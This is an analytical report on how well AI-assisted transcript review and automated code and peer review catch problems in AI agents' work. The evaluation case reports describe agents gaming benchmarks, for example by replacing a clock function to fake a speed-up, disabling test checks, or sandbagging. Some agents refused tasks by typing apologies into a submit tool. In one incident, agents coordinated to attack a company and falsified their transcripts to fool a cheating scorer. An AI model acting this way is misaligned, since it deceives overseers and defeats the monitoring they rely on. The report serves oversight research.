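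Users can inspect each prompt, the data that went into it and the results. They can also choose whether Docent waits for their approval before running a model step or approves it automatically. Manual approval lets a person correct a badly worded question before paying for thousands of answers, but it doesn't show whether the answers are correct.

Citations become less direct when one model reads another model's output. Transluce explains that each step can cite only the items it receives directly. In the example above, the final model reads summaries, so it cites those rather than the original transcripts. A reviewer who doubts a category has to open the summaries cited for it and then the transcripts they summarize.

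The wording of a question can also produce false findings. Transluce warns that a model asked to compare two runs is likely to report a difference even if there isn't a valid one. If a user suspects that one agent spends less time exploring files than another, Transluce recommends having the model estimate that time in each transcript separately and then comparing the results on a chart. It treats direct comparisons as a way to suggest hypotheses, not to confirm them.

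### What summaries leave out

If a summary omits a mistake, the model that groups the summaries can't count it. Suppose an agent makes three mistakes and the summary mentions two. The summary's citations help a reviewer confirm those two, but she would have to read the rest of the transcript to find the third.

Little direct evidence exists on how often summaries of agent transcripts omit something important. *SLS-Bench* (October 2026) concerns logs from computer systems, so its results may not apply to agents. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues measured catch rates for three kinds of summary, but those rates don't separate problems that the summaries left out from problems that people overlooked.

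METR's experiments provide some indirect evidence. The researchers had a model shorten agents' reasoning to at most half its length while keeping the key information. They also made versions that were vaguer, mixed several languages or contained irrelevant remarks. Scanners detected misbehaviour about as well with the altered reasoning as with the original.

This suggests that a shortened transcript can preserve the important signs of misbehaviour. But it was an easy test of summarising, because METR shortened only the agents' reasoning and left their actions in full. Many of the agents had also stated their intentions openly, which made the key information easy to identify.

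When METR removed all reasoning from the transcripts, scanners became noticeably worse at detecting sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Their detection of reward hacking (exploiting a task in an unintended way) hardly changed, although few of those runs had visible reasoning to remove. METR suggests that reward hacking usually appears in the agent's code, while sandbagging may appear only in its reasoning. A summary that covers only actions could therefore be adequate for finding reward hacking but nearly useless for finding sandbagging.

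In one of METR's examples, an agent that had to make a program run faster replaced the computer's clock function so that the measured running time would be 1,000 times shorter. It left a comment in the code describing the trick. The scanner, which used OpenAI's o4-mini model, gave the run a suspicion score of 0 out of 10, with an explanation that the agent had made valid improvements without manipulating any timers. A reviewer who read only that explanation, which omitted the clock replacement, would have been falsely reassured about the timing.

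### Checking a scanner against human labels

To validate a scanner, a team runs it, has people label some of the transcripts, and compares their labels with the scanner's. A simple random sample works badly if the behaviour the scanner looks for is rare. When 1% of transcripts contain it, a sample of 400 will include only about four cases, too few to estimate what share the scanner catches.

Dubois and colleagues therefore recommend sampling transcripts from every scanner category, from passed and failed tasks, from cases where the scanner was uncertain, and from those it did not flag. For very rare behaviour, a team can run a broader scanner first and have people label what it finds. For example, a team studying agents that look up answers online could start by flagging all internet use. The resulting test would still leave out any kind of cheating that the broader scanner couldn't detect.

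One careful person may be enough to label a simple fact, such as whether a tool call succeeded. For judgments such as whether an answer is harmful, the paper recommends several people, because they will often disagree.

Inspect Scout lets people add labels while viewing a scanner's results. Meridian Labs' *Workflow* calls this a natural way to work because people often judge the scanner's performance as they read. It saves effort but goes against the advice to label first. The over-reliance that Jain and colleagues found suggests that such labels could make a scanner look more accurate than it is.

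In the refusal example, one of the researchers labelled the validation set, because they considered refusals relatively objective. The scanner agreed with the labels on 99.0% of transcripts when it had to choose among all four categories. When it only had to decide whether a refusal had occurred, its F1 score was 0.998. F1 combines two measures, the catch rate and precision, which is the share of flagged transcripts that contain a real problem:

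F1 = 2 × precision × catch rate ÷ (precision + catch rate)

These results amount to about four mistakes in 400 transcripts on the detailed categories and one on the simpler question. They show that a scanner can agree almost perfectly with a person when the behaviour is easy to define. The study did not measure how much time the scanner saved reviewers.

The paper's account of the test is not fully consistent. It names GPT-5 as the scanner model but attributes the scores to Sonnet 4. It also describes the validation set of 400 transcripts as 25% of the dataset, but 25% of the 1,247 transcripts in the database would be about 312. The researchers found it hard to decide how many transcripts to label and based the 25% on METR's work. It would have been better to calculate the number from the precision they needed.

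While reviewing the results, the researchers noticed that some agents abandoned a challenge by claiming that it was unsolvable or that the software environment was faulty. They expanded the definition of indirect refusal to include claims that a challenge was unsolvable, then reran the scanner. The near-perfect scores seem to predate this change. If so, they measure how well the scanner applied a definition that the researchers later found too narrow.

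The new definition is also hard to apply because an agent that calls a challenge unsolvable may be avoiding work, honestly mistaken, or reporting a test that really is broken. Reviewers can't always tell which from the transcript, and a high agreement score doesn't establish whether all three cases should count as refusals.

Once a team has used a validation set to improve a scanner, that set no longer provides an independent test. Inspect Scout lets users keep one set of labels for development and another for the final check. Dubois and colleagues also say that teams must revalidate a scanner whenever they change its underlying model, even if the rubric stays the same.

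A correct verdict may still rest on the wrong evidence. Meridian Labs' *Validation* explains that when a scanner reports several findings about a transcript, the result counts as correct if at least one finding of the expected type matches the human label. A scanner could therefore miss the real deception in a transcript, mistake a harmless passage for deception, and still pass validation. People have to check the cited passages as well as the verdicts to catch this.

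Dubois and colleagues counted each model's refusals. Evaluators can use such a count to decide which low scores might understate a model's ability. To find out by how much, they would have to rerun the refused tasks in a way that avoids refusals.

### How accurate METR's scanners were

METR was already using language models to look for cheating in its evaluations, but it had no labelled dataset for testing them. Neev Parikh and Hjalmar Wijk therefore assembled 10,919 transcripts from 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks. People reviewed 2,690 of the transcripts and found relevant behaviour in 1,676 and none in the other 1,014. METR tested its language-model scanners only on transcripts that people had reviewed.

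The collection includes 103 natural examples of reward hacking. METR found few natural examples of behaviour resembling sandbagging and no severe ones, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform in various ways. Another model then edited Claude's reasoning to remove references to those instructions.

Each scanner gave a transcript a suspicion score from 0 to 10 with a reason. The best scanner, which used GPT-5, produced these results:

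| | Reward hacking | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of scoring a bad run above a benign one | 96% | 91% |
| Catch rate when 5% of benign runs raise a false alarm | 87% | 78% |

The first measure, often abbreviated AUROC, describes how well the scanner ranks transcripts, with ties counting as half. The second is more useful for planning a review. METR chose 5% because it estimated that its researchers could handle about that many false alarms during an evaluation. It did not report how long the researchers took to check the false alarms.

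The scanners rarely gave scores between 0 and 10, which left little room to raise the catch rate by flagging transcripts with lower scores and accepting more false alarms.

Dubois and colleagues cite METR's study as evidence that scanners show promise at detecting explicit signs of reward hacking, as opposed to subtler ones. METR's main results don't test this directly, because they compare reward hacking with sandbagging, not obvious cases with subtle ones. METR does give reasons to expect subtle cases to be harder, warning that skilled sandbagging might look like the work of a weaker model and that transcripts alone may not be enough to detect it.

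The scanners sometimes missed obvious cases too, such as the altered clock. METR also found several obvious instances of reward hacking in its GPT-5 evaluation that its scanners had not flagged. It attributes these failures partly to unrefined prompts, so better prompts and newer models might catch more.

The catch rates may be higher than scanners would achieve in ordinary use. METR found the natural cases of reward hacking through unusual scores, keyword searches and automated classification. Human reviewers then removed false alarms, but they couldn't add cases that all three methods had missed. If a scanner tends to miss the same kinds of cases, the test won't show it.

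An absence of flags is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. METR detected no relevant behaviour in the remaining 8,229 transcripts and presumed they were benign, but it estimated from the reviewed sample that 6% of these labels, or about 490, were wrong.

### Screening 10,000 transcripts

An invented example shows how error rates like METR's affect a reviewer's workload. Suppose a team has 10,000 transcripts, of which 100 (1%) contain the behaviour it is looking for. Its scanner catches 80% of these and flags 5% of the rest. A reviewer takes ten minutes to read a transcript and always recognises the behaviour.

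The scanner flags 80 real cases and 5% of the other 9,900 transcripts, which is 495 false alarms. The reviewer therefore reads 575 transcripts:

| | Read everything | Read only flagged transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts a person reads | 10,000 | 575 |
| Reading time | 1,667 hours | 96 hours |
| Real cases found | 100 | 80 |
| Real cases never seen | 0 | 20 |
| Reading time per case found | 16.7 hours | 1.2 hours |

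The scanner cuts reading time by 94% but misses 20% of the cases. If the team had only 96 hours and used them to read 575 randomly chosen transcripts, it would expect to find about six cases. The scanner is therefore a great improvement for a team that couldn't read everything anyway, but it is a poor substitute for full review if each missed case would do serious harm.

Only 14% of the flagged transcripts contain a real case, even though the scanner flags just 5% of harmless transcripts, because harmless transcripts outnumber real cases 99 to 1. The reviewer will read about six false alarms for every case she finds, which might make her less attentive.

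In this example, the reading time depends mostly on the false-alarm rate, and the number of missed cases depends on the catch rate. If the false-alarm rate fell to 1%, the reviewer would read 179 transcripts in about 30 hours but still miss 20 cases. If the catch rate rose to 90% instead, she would read 585 transcripts in about 98 hours and miss 10.

Labelling 400 transcripts for validation, at ten minutes each, adds 67 hours, for a total of about 162. The team can reuse those labels for later scans of similar transcripts. Complicated runs are likely to take longer than ten minutes each. If each took half an hour, as one pass did for the web-research runs in *TRAIL*, reading the flagged transcripts would take 288 hours.

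A scanner can create this workload and still get a high validation score. Inspect Scout's main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the catch rate and the share of harmless transcripts that the scanner correctly leaves unflagged. Here it is (80% + 95%) ÷ 2, or 87.5%, even though most flags will be false alarms.

F1 is misleading for a different reason, which is that it depends on how common the behaviour is in the validation set. If the team tested the same scanner on 100 real cases and 100 harmless transcripts, it would expect 80 correct flags and 5 false alarms, which gives a precision of 94% and an F1 of 0.86. In the full collection, the scanner has the same catch rate and false-alarm rate, but its precision is 14% and its F1 is 0.24. To predict the workload, the team should apply those two rates to its best estimate of how common the behaviour is.

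A second scanner could catch some of the cases the first one misses. Suppose it has the same error rates as the first but makes its mistakes independently, and the reviewer reads every transcript that either one flags. The number of cases she never sees falls from 20 to 4, while her reading rises to about 1,061 transcripts, or 177 hours. If the second scanner instead misses the same cases as the first but raises different false alarms, she reads for about 174 hours and still never sees 20 cases. She could tell which situation she is in only by reading a sample of the transcripts that neither scanner flagged.

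## Case reports from evaluations and an incident investigation

In four published cases, teams used transcript tools on real collections. In three, evaluators wanted to know whether their tests measured what they were supposed to measure. In the fourth, outside investigators tried to work out how AI agents had come to attack a company. None of these teams knew how many problems there were to find, unlike the researchers who ran the experiments with planted bugs.

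### Refusals behind a pass rate

In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) analysed 6,390 transcripts from nine models made by two developers. Each model made ten attempts at each of 71 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, the agent had to find a hidden piece of text and hand it in with a "submit" tool. A model's score was the share of tasks it solved at least once, and the newest models from the two developers scored 55%.

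AISI staff first read a sample of failed runs from ten tasks and noticed that one model, B4, kept refusing to work and typed its refusals into the submit tool. They then counted how often this happened. About 30% of B4's transcripts ran to roughly 800 messages, and 95% of B4's messages in those transcripts were versions of the same apology. B4 used the submit tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. A keyword search of transcripts from another model, B5, found refusals in 10% of the transcripts and usage-policy warnings in 31%.

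AISI concluded that it couldn't say whether B4 could solve tasks it had not attempted. How much the refusals lowered B4's score depends on how they were spread across tasks. Suppose B4 has a 50% chance of solving a task each time it tries. If it refuses three of the ten attempts at every task, it still has a 99% chance of solving each task at least once. If it refuses every attempt at 30% of the tasks, its score can't rise above 70%. There is some sign that the refusals were concentrated in certain tasks, because B4 hardly used its main tools in seven of ten failed runs that AISI charted. But AISI picked those runs from tasks that no model solved, and it did not rerun the tasks with the refusals fixed, so B4's ability remains unknown.

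Counting also exposed a problem with the settings. AISI had set all reasoning models to "high" reasoning, but one developer's models used hardly any reasoning tokens.

AISI used GPT-4.1 for only part of the analysis. The model checked ten failed runs from each of the nine models, one message at a time, for statements such as "the task can't be solved with the information provided". AISI had first tried giving it whole transcripts, but checking single messages was more reliable. Checking the 90 transcripts for one statement cost about £30. At that rate, checking all 6,390 would cost about £2,100 per statement, but the actual cost would probably be lower because failed runs tend to be longer than successful ones.

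These scans found a less obvious kind of refusal. In 20 to 60% of their messages, three older models declared the task unsolvable, asked for more information or told the user what to do. AISI only spot-checked the scanner's labels and acknowledges that it should have validated them statistically. It did not measure reviewing time or missed cases. Human reading and simple counts revealed the most serious fault, B4's refusals, so the case doesn't show that finding it required a language model.

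### Cheating too rare for spot checks

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, searched its past evaluations for cheating. It counted a run as cheating if the agent solved a task by exploiting a gap between what the task was meant to measure and how the test worked. According to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), there were too many tests and models for people to read every transcript.

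CAISI had three language models review each transcript. The models also received a rubric for the test, the original score and information about the intended solution. Each model could report cheating with a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the relevant message numbers. The published results include only cases with an average confidence of at least 5.

Averaging the three models' scores reduces the effect of one model's mistakes, but it can also hide a case that only one model correctly identifies. If a model that reports nothing counts as zero, a case that one model reports with full confidence averages 3.3 out of 10 and is excluded. At least two of the three models would then have to recognise a form of cheating for it to appear in the results.

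NIST published these rates as lower bounds. The last column, which is calculated from them, gives the chance that a random sample of 100 transcripts would include at least one case:

| Test | How agents cheated | Transcripts solved by cheating | Chance of a case in 100 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found answers online | 0.3% | 26% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | Looked up newer versions of the code | 0.1% | 10% |
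| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks in the software tests | 0.2% | 18% |
| CVE-Bench (exploiting known flaws) | Crashed the server without using the specified flaw | 4.8% | 99% |

A person reading 100 transcripts would almost certainly have come across the cheating on CVE-Bench but would probably have missed each of the other kinds. The tool therefore had the greatest advantage over a spot check where cheating was rare.

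The published rates come without transcript counts. For Cybench, NIST attributes three cases to OpenAI's GPT-5 and one to its o3. Four cases at a rate of 0.3% imply roughly 1,100 to 1,600 transcripts.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes how people helped build the tool by reading what early versions flagged, correcting the rubric and saving their labels for later validation. CAISI deliberately started with "overzealous" reviewer models, which might flag every internet search. People could remove false alarms later, but they would have had no reason to look for a kind of cheating that the models never flagged. Disagreements between the models also showed where the rubric was unclear.

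Giving the models the intended solutions made them considerably more reliable, especially on security puzzles, where the correct route can look strange. This may also help with shared blind spots, because a reviewer model that has the solution can compare the agent's route with it instead of relying only on its own idea of what looks legitimate. CAISI did not test this possibility separately.

Some of the review tool's false alarms came from the tests' own rules. CVE-Bench's rules prohibited agents from looking up any additional information about a vulnerability, but CAISI thought it reasonable for them to download and inspect the software's source code. The tool raised fewer false alarms when CAISI put clearer rules in the prompts. CAISI also decided to run coding tests offline and to limit internet access in security tests to software installation and approved sites. These changes could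 make later scores more trustworthy even if the tool had missed many cases.

CAISI does not report how long people spent on the flagged transcripts, what share of the flags were false alarms, or how many cases the tool missed. Its advice overlaps with the seven-step method of Dubois and colleagues. However, *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* says that CAISI contributed its lessons to that paper, so the two accounts are not independent support for the same practices.

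### Testing a finding by repairing the task

Transluce used Docent to examine GPT-4o's attempts at InterCode, a benchmark for assessing the cyber risk of AI systems. Docent found that the test environment lacked some software packages that GPT-4o had tried to use. After Transluce added them, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 68.6% to 78%, so about 30% of the apparent failures disappeared.

Repairing the tasks tests Docent's finding in a way that rereading the transcripts can't, because adding the packages should have made little difference if Docent had misidentified the problem. However, scores also vary by chance between sets of runs, and Transluce's announcement gives neither the number of runs nor a margin of error.

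The announcement also doesn't state how many transcripts Docent read, how much people checked, how long the work took or whether other broken tasks remained. Transluce chose this example to demonstrate its own software. The case is good evidence that Docent can find a fault worth fixing, but not of how often it does.

### Three investigators and 1,300 transcripts

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a hacking benchmark attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found over three visits to OpenAI's offices, totalling six days. The researchers took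 no payment, but OpenAI set the scope of their investigation and could remove confidential details from their report.

About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate on a shared message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the benchmark's scoring worked so they could cheat.

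The investigators received the contents of the board and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Even at one million tokens each, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours per transcript, or some 65,000 hours for the whole collection. That is more than 30 working years. Wijk and colleagues therefore delegated most of the reading to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The main part of the work went as follows:

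1. GPT-5.6 Sol read every transcript in segments, looking for one kind of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive people. It listed the most relevant entries, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5. The investigators ran twelve of these sweeps over the full collection.
2. Other AI agents read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the rest, went back to some of the transcripts, and wrote up their conclusions.
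3. The investigators read many of the board's messages and selected parts of many transcripts. The AI agents had usually picked out these parts, though the investigators also read some at random and some that OpenAI's researchers suggested.

The AI agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators did not have time to read and use much of the analysis from three of the twelve sweeps. OpenAI supplied the computing free. It would otherwise have cost about $400,000, or about $300 per transcript, although that total also covered work on the message board and repeated analyses.

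Wijk and colleagues think a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible without AI in the time they had, and the length of the transcripts supports this view. They made no timed comparison, so the case can't show how much time AI saved on work that people could otherwise have done.

### How the investigators checked the AI's work

The investigators could check the AI's output most easily when they could compare it with information from outside the analysis. For example, the transcripts did not record when each action happened, so they used AI agents to build a method for estimating the times. OpenAI then supplied the exact times of 20 actions, and the estimates were accurate to within a few minutes.

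The investigators also tested whether their collection of transcripts was complete. They drew 100 random messages from the board and had an AI agent search for the transcript that each came from. It found the exact action behind 93 messages and the probable author of six more. Some transcripts had gaps, so Wijk and colleagues estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. This estimate covers only the completeness of the collection, and the AI could still have overlooked important events in it.

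An earlier version of the same test shows how much such a search can miss. During the second visit, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They tried to trace 15 messages about the attack to their authors and succeeded with three. OpenAI later searched the same transcripts more thoroughly and traced six, so the first search had missed at least half of the messages that could be traced. A larger replication by OpenAI suggested that the 285 transcripts contained only about 30% of the relevant activity, and OpenAI then supplied the fuller collection.

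Broader judgments were harder to check because messages and reasoning made little sense out of context. The investigators still caught several errors, some only after a long time. One AI agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A sweep for agents that had considered alerting people produced ten hits, but only three to six were real.

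GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to accept the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description. GPT-5.6 Sol's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another AI agent to review the episode, its view was even further from their own, as it suggested that the original account might have made the behaviour sound too concerning.

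A shared blind spot could produce this kind of error. About 5% of the agents in the incident also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and nearly all the rest used an unreleased OpenAI model. Wijk and colleagues worry that the AI's summaries described the agents' reasoning too charitably or made their coordination look too impressive. They noticed no deliberate lies but are not confident they would have detected any. They did not repeat the analysis with another developer's model, so it isn't possible to tell whether the errors came from the models' similarity or from the difficulty of the task.

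### When the transcript itself is false

Agents falsified entries in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%. They were trying to deceive an automated scorer that they expected to read their transcripts for signs of cheating, but OpenAI was not using one. All the falsifications that the investigators found were small tests and were obvious once someone looked at them.

Even so, an early AI sweep for deception missed them, and the investigators discovered them only in follow-up work. They then added a sweep specifically for tampering, which led them to the 96 cases. That sweep also missed some falsified transcripts, including that of the agent that had started the message board. Wijk and colleagues therefore expect the true share to be somewhat above 7%, and they can't rule out subtler falsification that they failed to recognise.

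The wording of the question also affected the results. The tampering sweep found that at least 20% of the agents were clearly interested in altering their transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria that also included some other ways of interfering with the scorer.

False entries in a transcript defeat many of the usual checks on a review tool. Suppose a transcript contains an entry saying that an agent ran a harmless test when it did something else. An accurate summary will repeat the false statement. A citation won't expose it, because the reviewer can only use the citation to check the summary against the transcript, and the two match. Several scanners may agree because they all read the same false entry, and a person who reads that part of the transcript without AI help will also be misled.

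In this incident, the agents' transcripts still showed their preparations for falsifying entries. A reader with the full record could therefore become suspicious, while someone who saw only a summary of the later steps would have been less likely to. But reading the full record helps only if the agents leave traces, and more successful tampering might leave none.

A better safeguard is to compare the transcript with a record that the agent can't change. The message board gave the investigators a second source, although they couldn't completely rule out that agents had altered it too. Agents also edited some logs they could reach, but this didn't affect the transcripts the investigators read, because a different system had recorded them. Developers who want to rely on transcript review therefore need to protect the recording system as well as improve the tools that read the transcripts.

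### Why these cases give no catch rate

Case reports can establish that a problem exists, because people can open the cited passage and check it against other evidence. They can also show that a tool can find rare events in a collection too large for people to read. If people confirm the flagged cases, the count is a minimum for how often the problem occurs. Case reports can't show what share of the problems the tool caught, because nobody knows how many it missed.

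The investigators could not tell from the 96 falsified transcripts they found what share of the total the search had caught. The share would be 92% if there were 104 in all, but 24% if there were 400.

The four cases also lacked comparison groups, so they can't show how reviewers would have done without the tools. Published cases may also be skewed toward successes, since an evaluator has more reason to write about a search that uncovered cheating than about one that produced only false alarms.

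Dubois and colleagues advise reading a random sample of unflagged transcripts, which would give an estimate of the missed cases. But reading even 60 of the Hugging Face transcripts would take about 3,000 hours at the speed assumed above.

Testing the tool on cases that people have already found takes less effort. In a later study of cheating, AISI used manually identified examples to estimate how often its monitor missed cheating, but it still describes its results as lower bounds. As with METR's labelled transcripts, such a test can't cover kinds of cheating that people overlooked.

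Teams can also estimate a search's catch rate by comparing it with a separate search of the same material, as happened by accident with the 15 messages. If the two searches make errors independently, the share of the second search's results that the first also found estimates the first search's catch rate. OpenAI found six authors, and if these included the three that the investigators had found, the investigators' estimated catch rate is 50%. This estimate is very rough because the numbers are so small, and it will be too high if both searches tend to miss the same cases, which is likely when similar models carry them out.

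## Field evidence from code review and peer review

In ordinary work, as in the case reports, nobody has a complete list of the errors, so field studies rely on records that companies and conferences already keep, such as how quickly people approve code and whether authors act on comments. These records cover far more work than any experiment, but they rarely show how many errors reviewers missed.

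### Twice as much code per developer

Most software teams review code through pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues can examine before the code is merged into the main program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines 196,212 pull requests and 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

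By April 2026, the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored by then, so reviewers were mostly checking AI output. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so the average reviewer handled about twice as many.

Automated review covered much of the extra work:

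| Share of pull requests with | Before the increase | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. If the shares in the table apply to the same months, the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to 99, and the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to 65. The median reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month but gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment as before. Some of these approvals may have followed a careful reading, so they aren't proof that reviewers had become careless.

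AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a decision than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjustment for size. Across the company, the slowest tenth of pull requests kept getting slower during 2025 and then sped up, but pull requests that received written human comments stayed slower than before the increase. He et al. conclude that the company kept pace by letting more work bypass human review, rather than by making human review faster.

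The usual signs of quality changed little. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, and the share of pull requests that reverted earlier changes fell slightly. In the week after merging an AI-authored pull request, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging other work. They were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, which suggests they were simply busier.

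He and colleagues see these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They acknowledge that the measures miss defects, incidents and code that becomes harder to maintain. The study also can't isolate the effect of AI review, because developers at the company wrote more code with AI while reviewers commented on a smaller share of it.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* examined public AI-related repositories from 224 organisations. By June 2026, human review comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for pull requests that used AI and to 46% for the rest. Cleaner code would also attract fewer comments, so the decline alone doesn't show that reviewers missed more.

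AI review may not relieve the pressure on reviewers. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company and found no correlation between using AI review and having less difficulty keeping up with pull requests. However, the most overloaded developers may be the most likely to use AI review, which could hide a benefit.

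### Time to merge

The code-hosting site GitHub released an AI reviewer, Copilot Reviewer, in February 2025. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) compared two groups of open-source maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts: 689 who began using the tool and 1,902 who did not. After adoption, the 689 reviewed about 10% more pull requests and dealt with about 14% more review comments on each.

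Pull requests from human accounts jumped in the first month and later fell below those of the comparison group, while pull requests from bots kept rising. Most of the bots followed fixed rules to make routine changes, and the researchers did not measure how much AI the human contributors used. The study is therefore better evidence about maintainers' workload than about checking AI output.

Compared with open pull requests that Copilot had not reviewed, those it had reviewed were about 4% more likely to be merged at any given moment if they came from a person, and 21.5% less likely if they came from a bot. The comparison group appears to combine human and bot contributions, so the lower figure for bots may reflect how maintainers treat bots' pull requests, whether or not Copilot reviews them. Maintainers also chose when to use Copilot. Its speed advantage shrank as changes got larger.

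*Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) reports that the average time to close a pull request at one company rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes after the company introduced a review bot. In one project the time rose from 2 hours 48 minutes to 4 hours 38 minutes, and in another it fell from 6 hours 6 minutes to 3 hours 7 minutes. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the company may explain some of the difference.

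All these figures measure elapsed time, including time a pull request spends in a queue. A change that takes longer to merge may take less of a reviewer's time. A quick merge may mean that nobody looked closely. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests that people produced with AI closed without an explicit review. Those from contributors who did not own the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members.

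### Whether developers act on comments

Field studies often judge an AI reviewer by the share of its comments that developers act on. This share varies widely:

| Reviewer | Comments acted on |
|---|---|
| Four AI tools on GitHub | 0.9–19.2% |
| People, in the same GitHub study | 60% |
| Google's AutoCommenter | About 40% |
| OpenAI's code reviewer | 52.7% |
| Company review bot | 73.8% |

The GitHub figures come from *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025), which used a language model to judge whether later edits addressed each of 5,652 comments. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) reports the figure for AutoCommenter, which checks code against Google's written guidelines. The last figure is from the company where pull requests took longer to close, so a team can find a tool's comments useful without finishing its work sooner.

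The tools checked different code, and the studies did not all count the same thing. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) points out that a developer can apply a suggested edit or close a discussion without fixing the underlying problem.

OpenAI's reviewer is especially relevant because it checks code written by the same underlying model. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe how the company trained it to search whole code repositories and run programs. The researchers deliberately accepted a lower catch rate in exchange for fewer false alarms, because they expected developers to ignore a noisy tool. They wanted comments with a high expected value, which they define as

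P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct comment saves 60 minutes, every comment takes 5 minutes to check, and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment with a 50% chance of being correct then saves 20 minutes on average (30 − 5 − 5), while one with a 10% chance loses 8. The break-even chance is about 21%, so a tool that comments only above that threshold would leave out 100 possible bugs that each had a 15% chance of being real, even though about 15 of them would be. A tool may therefore have detected possible bugs even when its review contains no comments.

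The reviewer comments on 36% of pull requests that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, writes entirely by itself. Authors change the code in response to 46% of these comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. Trębacz and colleagues take this as a sign that the reviewer remains similarly effective on Codex's work. But the comparison covers only comments the reviewer made, so it leaves out errors that Codex and the reviewer both miss.

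Another of the researchers' tests gives more reason for concern. The reviewer consistently found a smaller share of the known bugs in Codex's code than in human code. This could be because the reviewer shares Codex's blind spots, or because the bugs in Codex's code are harder to find. The known bugs came from human-verified comments by an earlier review model, so the test leaves out any bug that model missed.

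Trębacz and colleagues also report that fewer merged pull requests now need later bug fixes, but they give no figures, and they don't report how much time people spent reviewing. They warn that teams could start treating a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

### Two randomised trials in peer review

Academic conferences provide stronger causal evidence because organisers can randomly assign AI help to reviewers. Most of the papers they review are not AI output, so these trials are evidence about how AI help changes reviewers, not about blind spots shared by the AI that helps with a review and the AI that produced the work.

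*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) describes a trial at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference with 11,603 submissions. One hour after a reviewer submitted a review, a language model posted feedback meant to make uninformative reviews more useful. The researchers randomised whole papers, so in one condition all of a paper's reviews received feedback and in another none did. The tool gave feedback on more than 20,000 reviews.

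*When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) summarises the results. Of the reviewers who received feedback, 27% revised their reviews. The revised reviews became 80 words longer on average, and evaluators judged them more informative. Across everyone who received feedback, the average increase was only about 22 words. Reviewers were also more active in the later discussion with authors.

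The tool commented on the reviews but did not check the papers for mistakes the reviewers had missed. A reviewer could respond to the feedback by explaining an objection more clearly, without finding any new flaws. The results also don't show whether the feedback saved time, and revising a finished review presumably takes extra time.

Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, tested two rules at ICML 2026, another machine-learning conference. One banned reviewers from using language models. The other let them use models to understand papers and polish their own writing, but not to judge papers or draft reviews. Of the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either rule, the organisers randomly put 1,686 under the ban.

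| | AI banned | Limited use allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score, out of 6 | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Reviewers' confidence, out of 5 | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Average review length | 3,383 characters | 3,633 characters |

The senior reviewers who oversaw the process rated reviews 0.08 points higher, on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, when the rules allowed AI. Adjusting for review length halved this difference. The organisers also randomly assigned some reviewers to each rule, and Kim and colleagues compared the groups' reviews of the same 940 papers. Reviewers who could use AI wrote 199 more characters on average, but their reviews were not rated higher.

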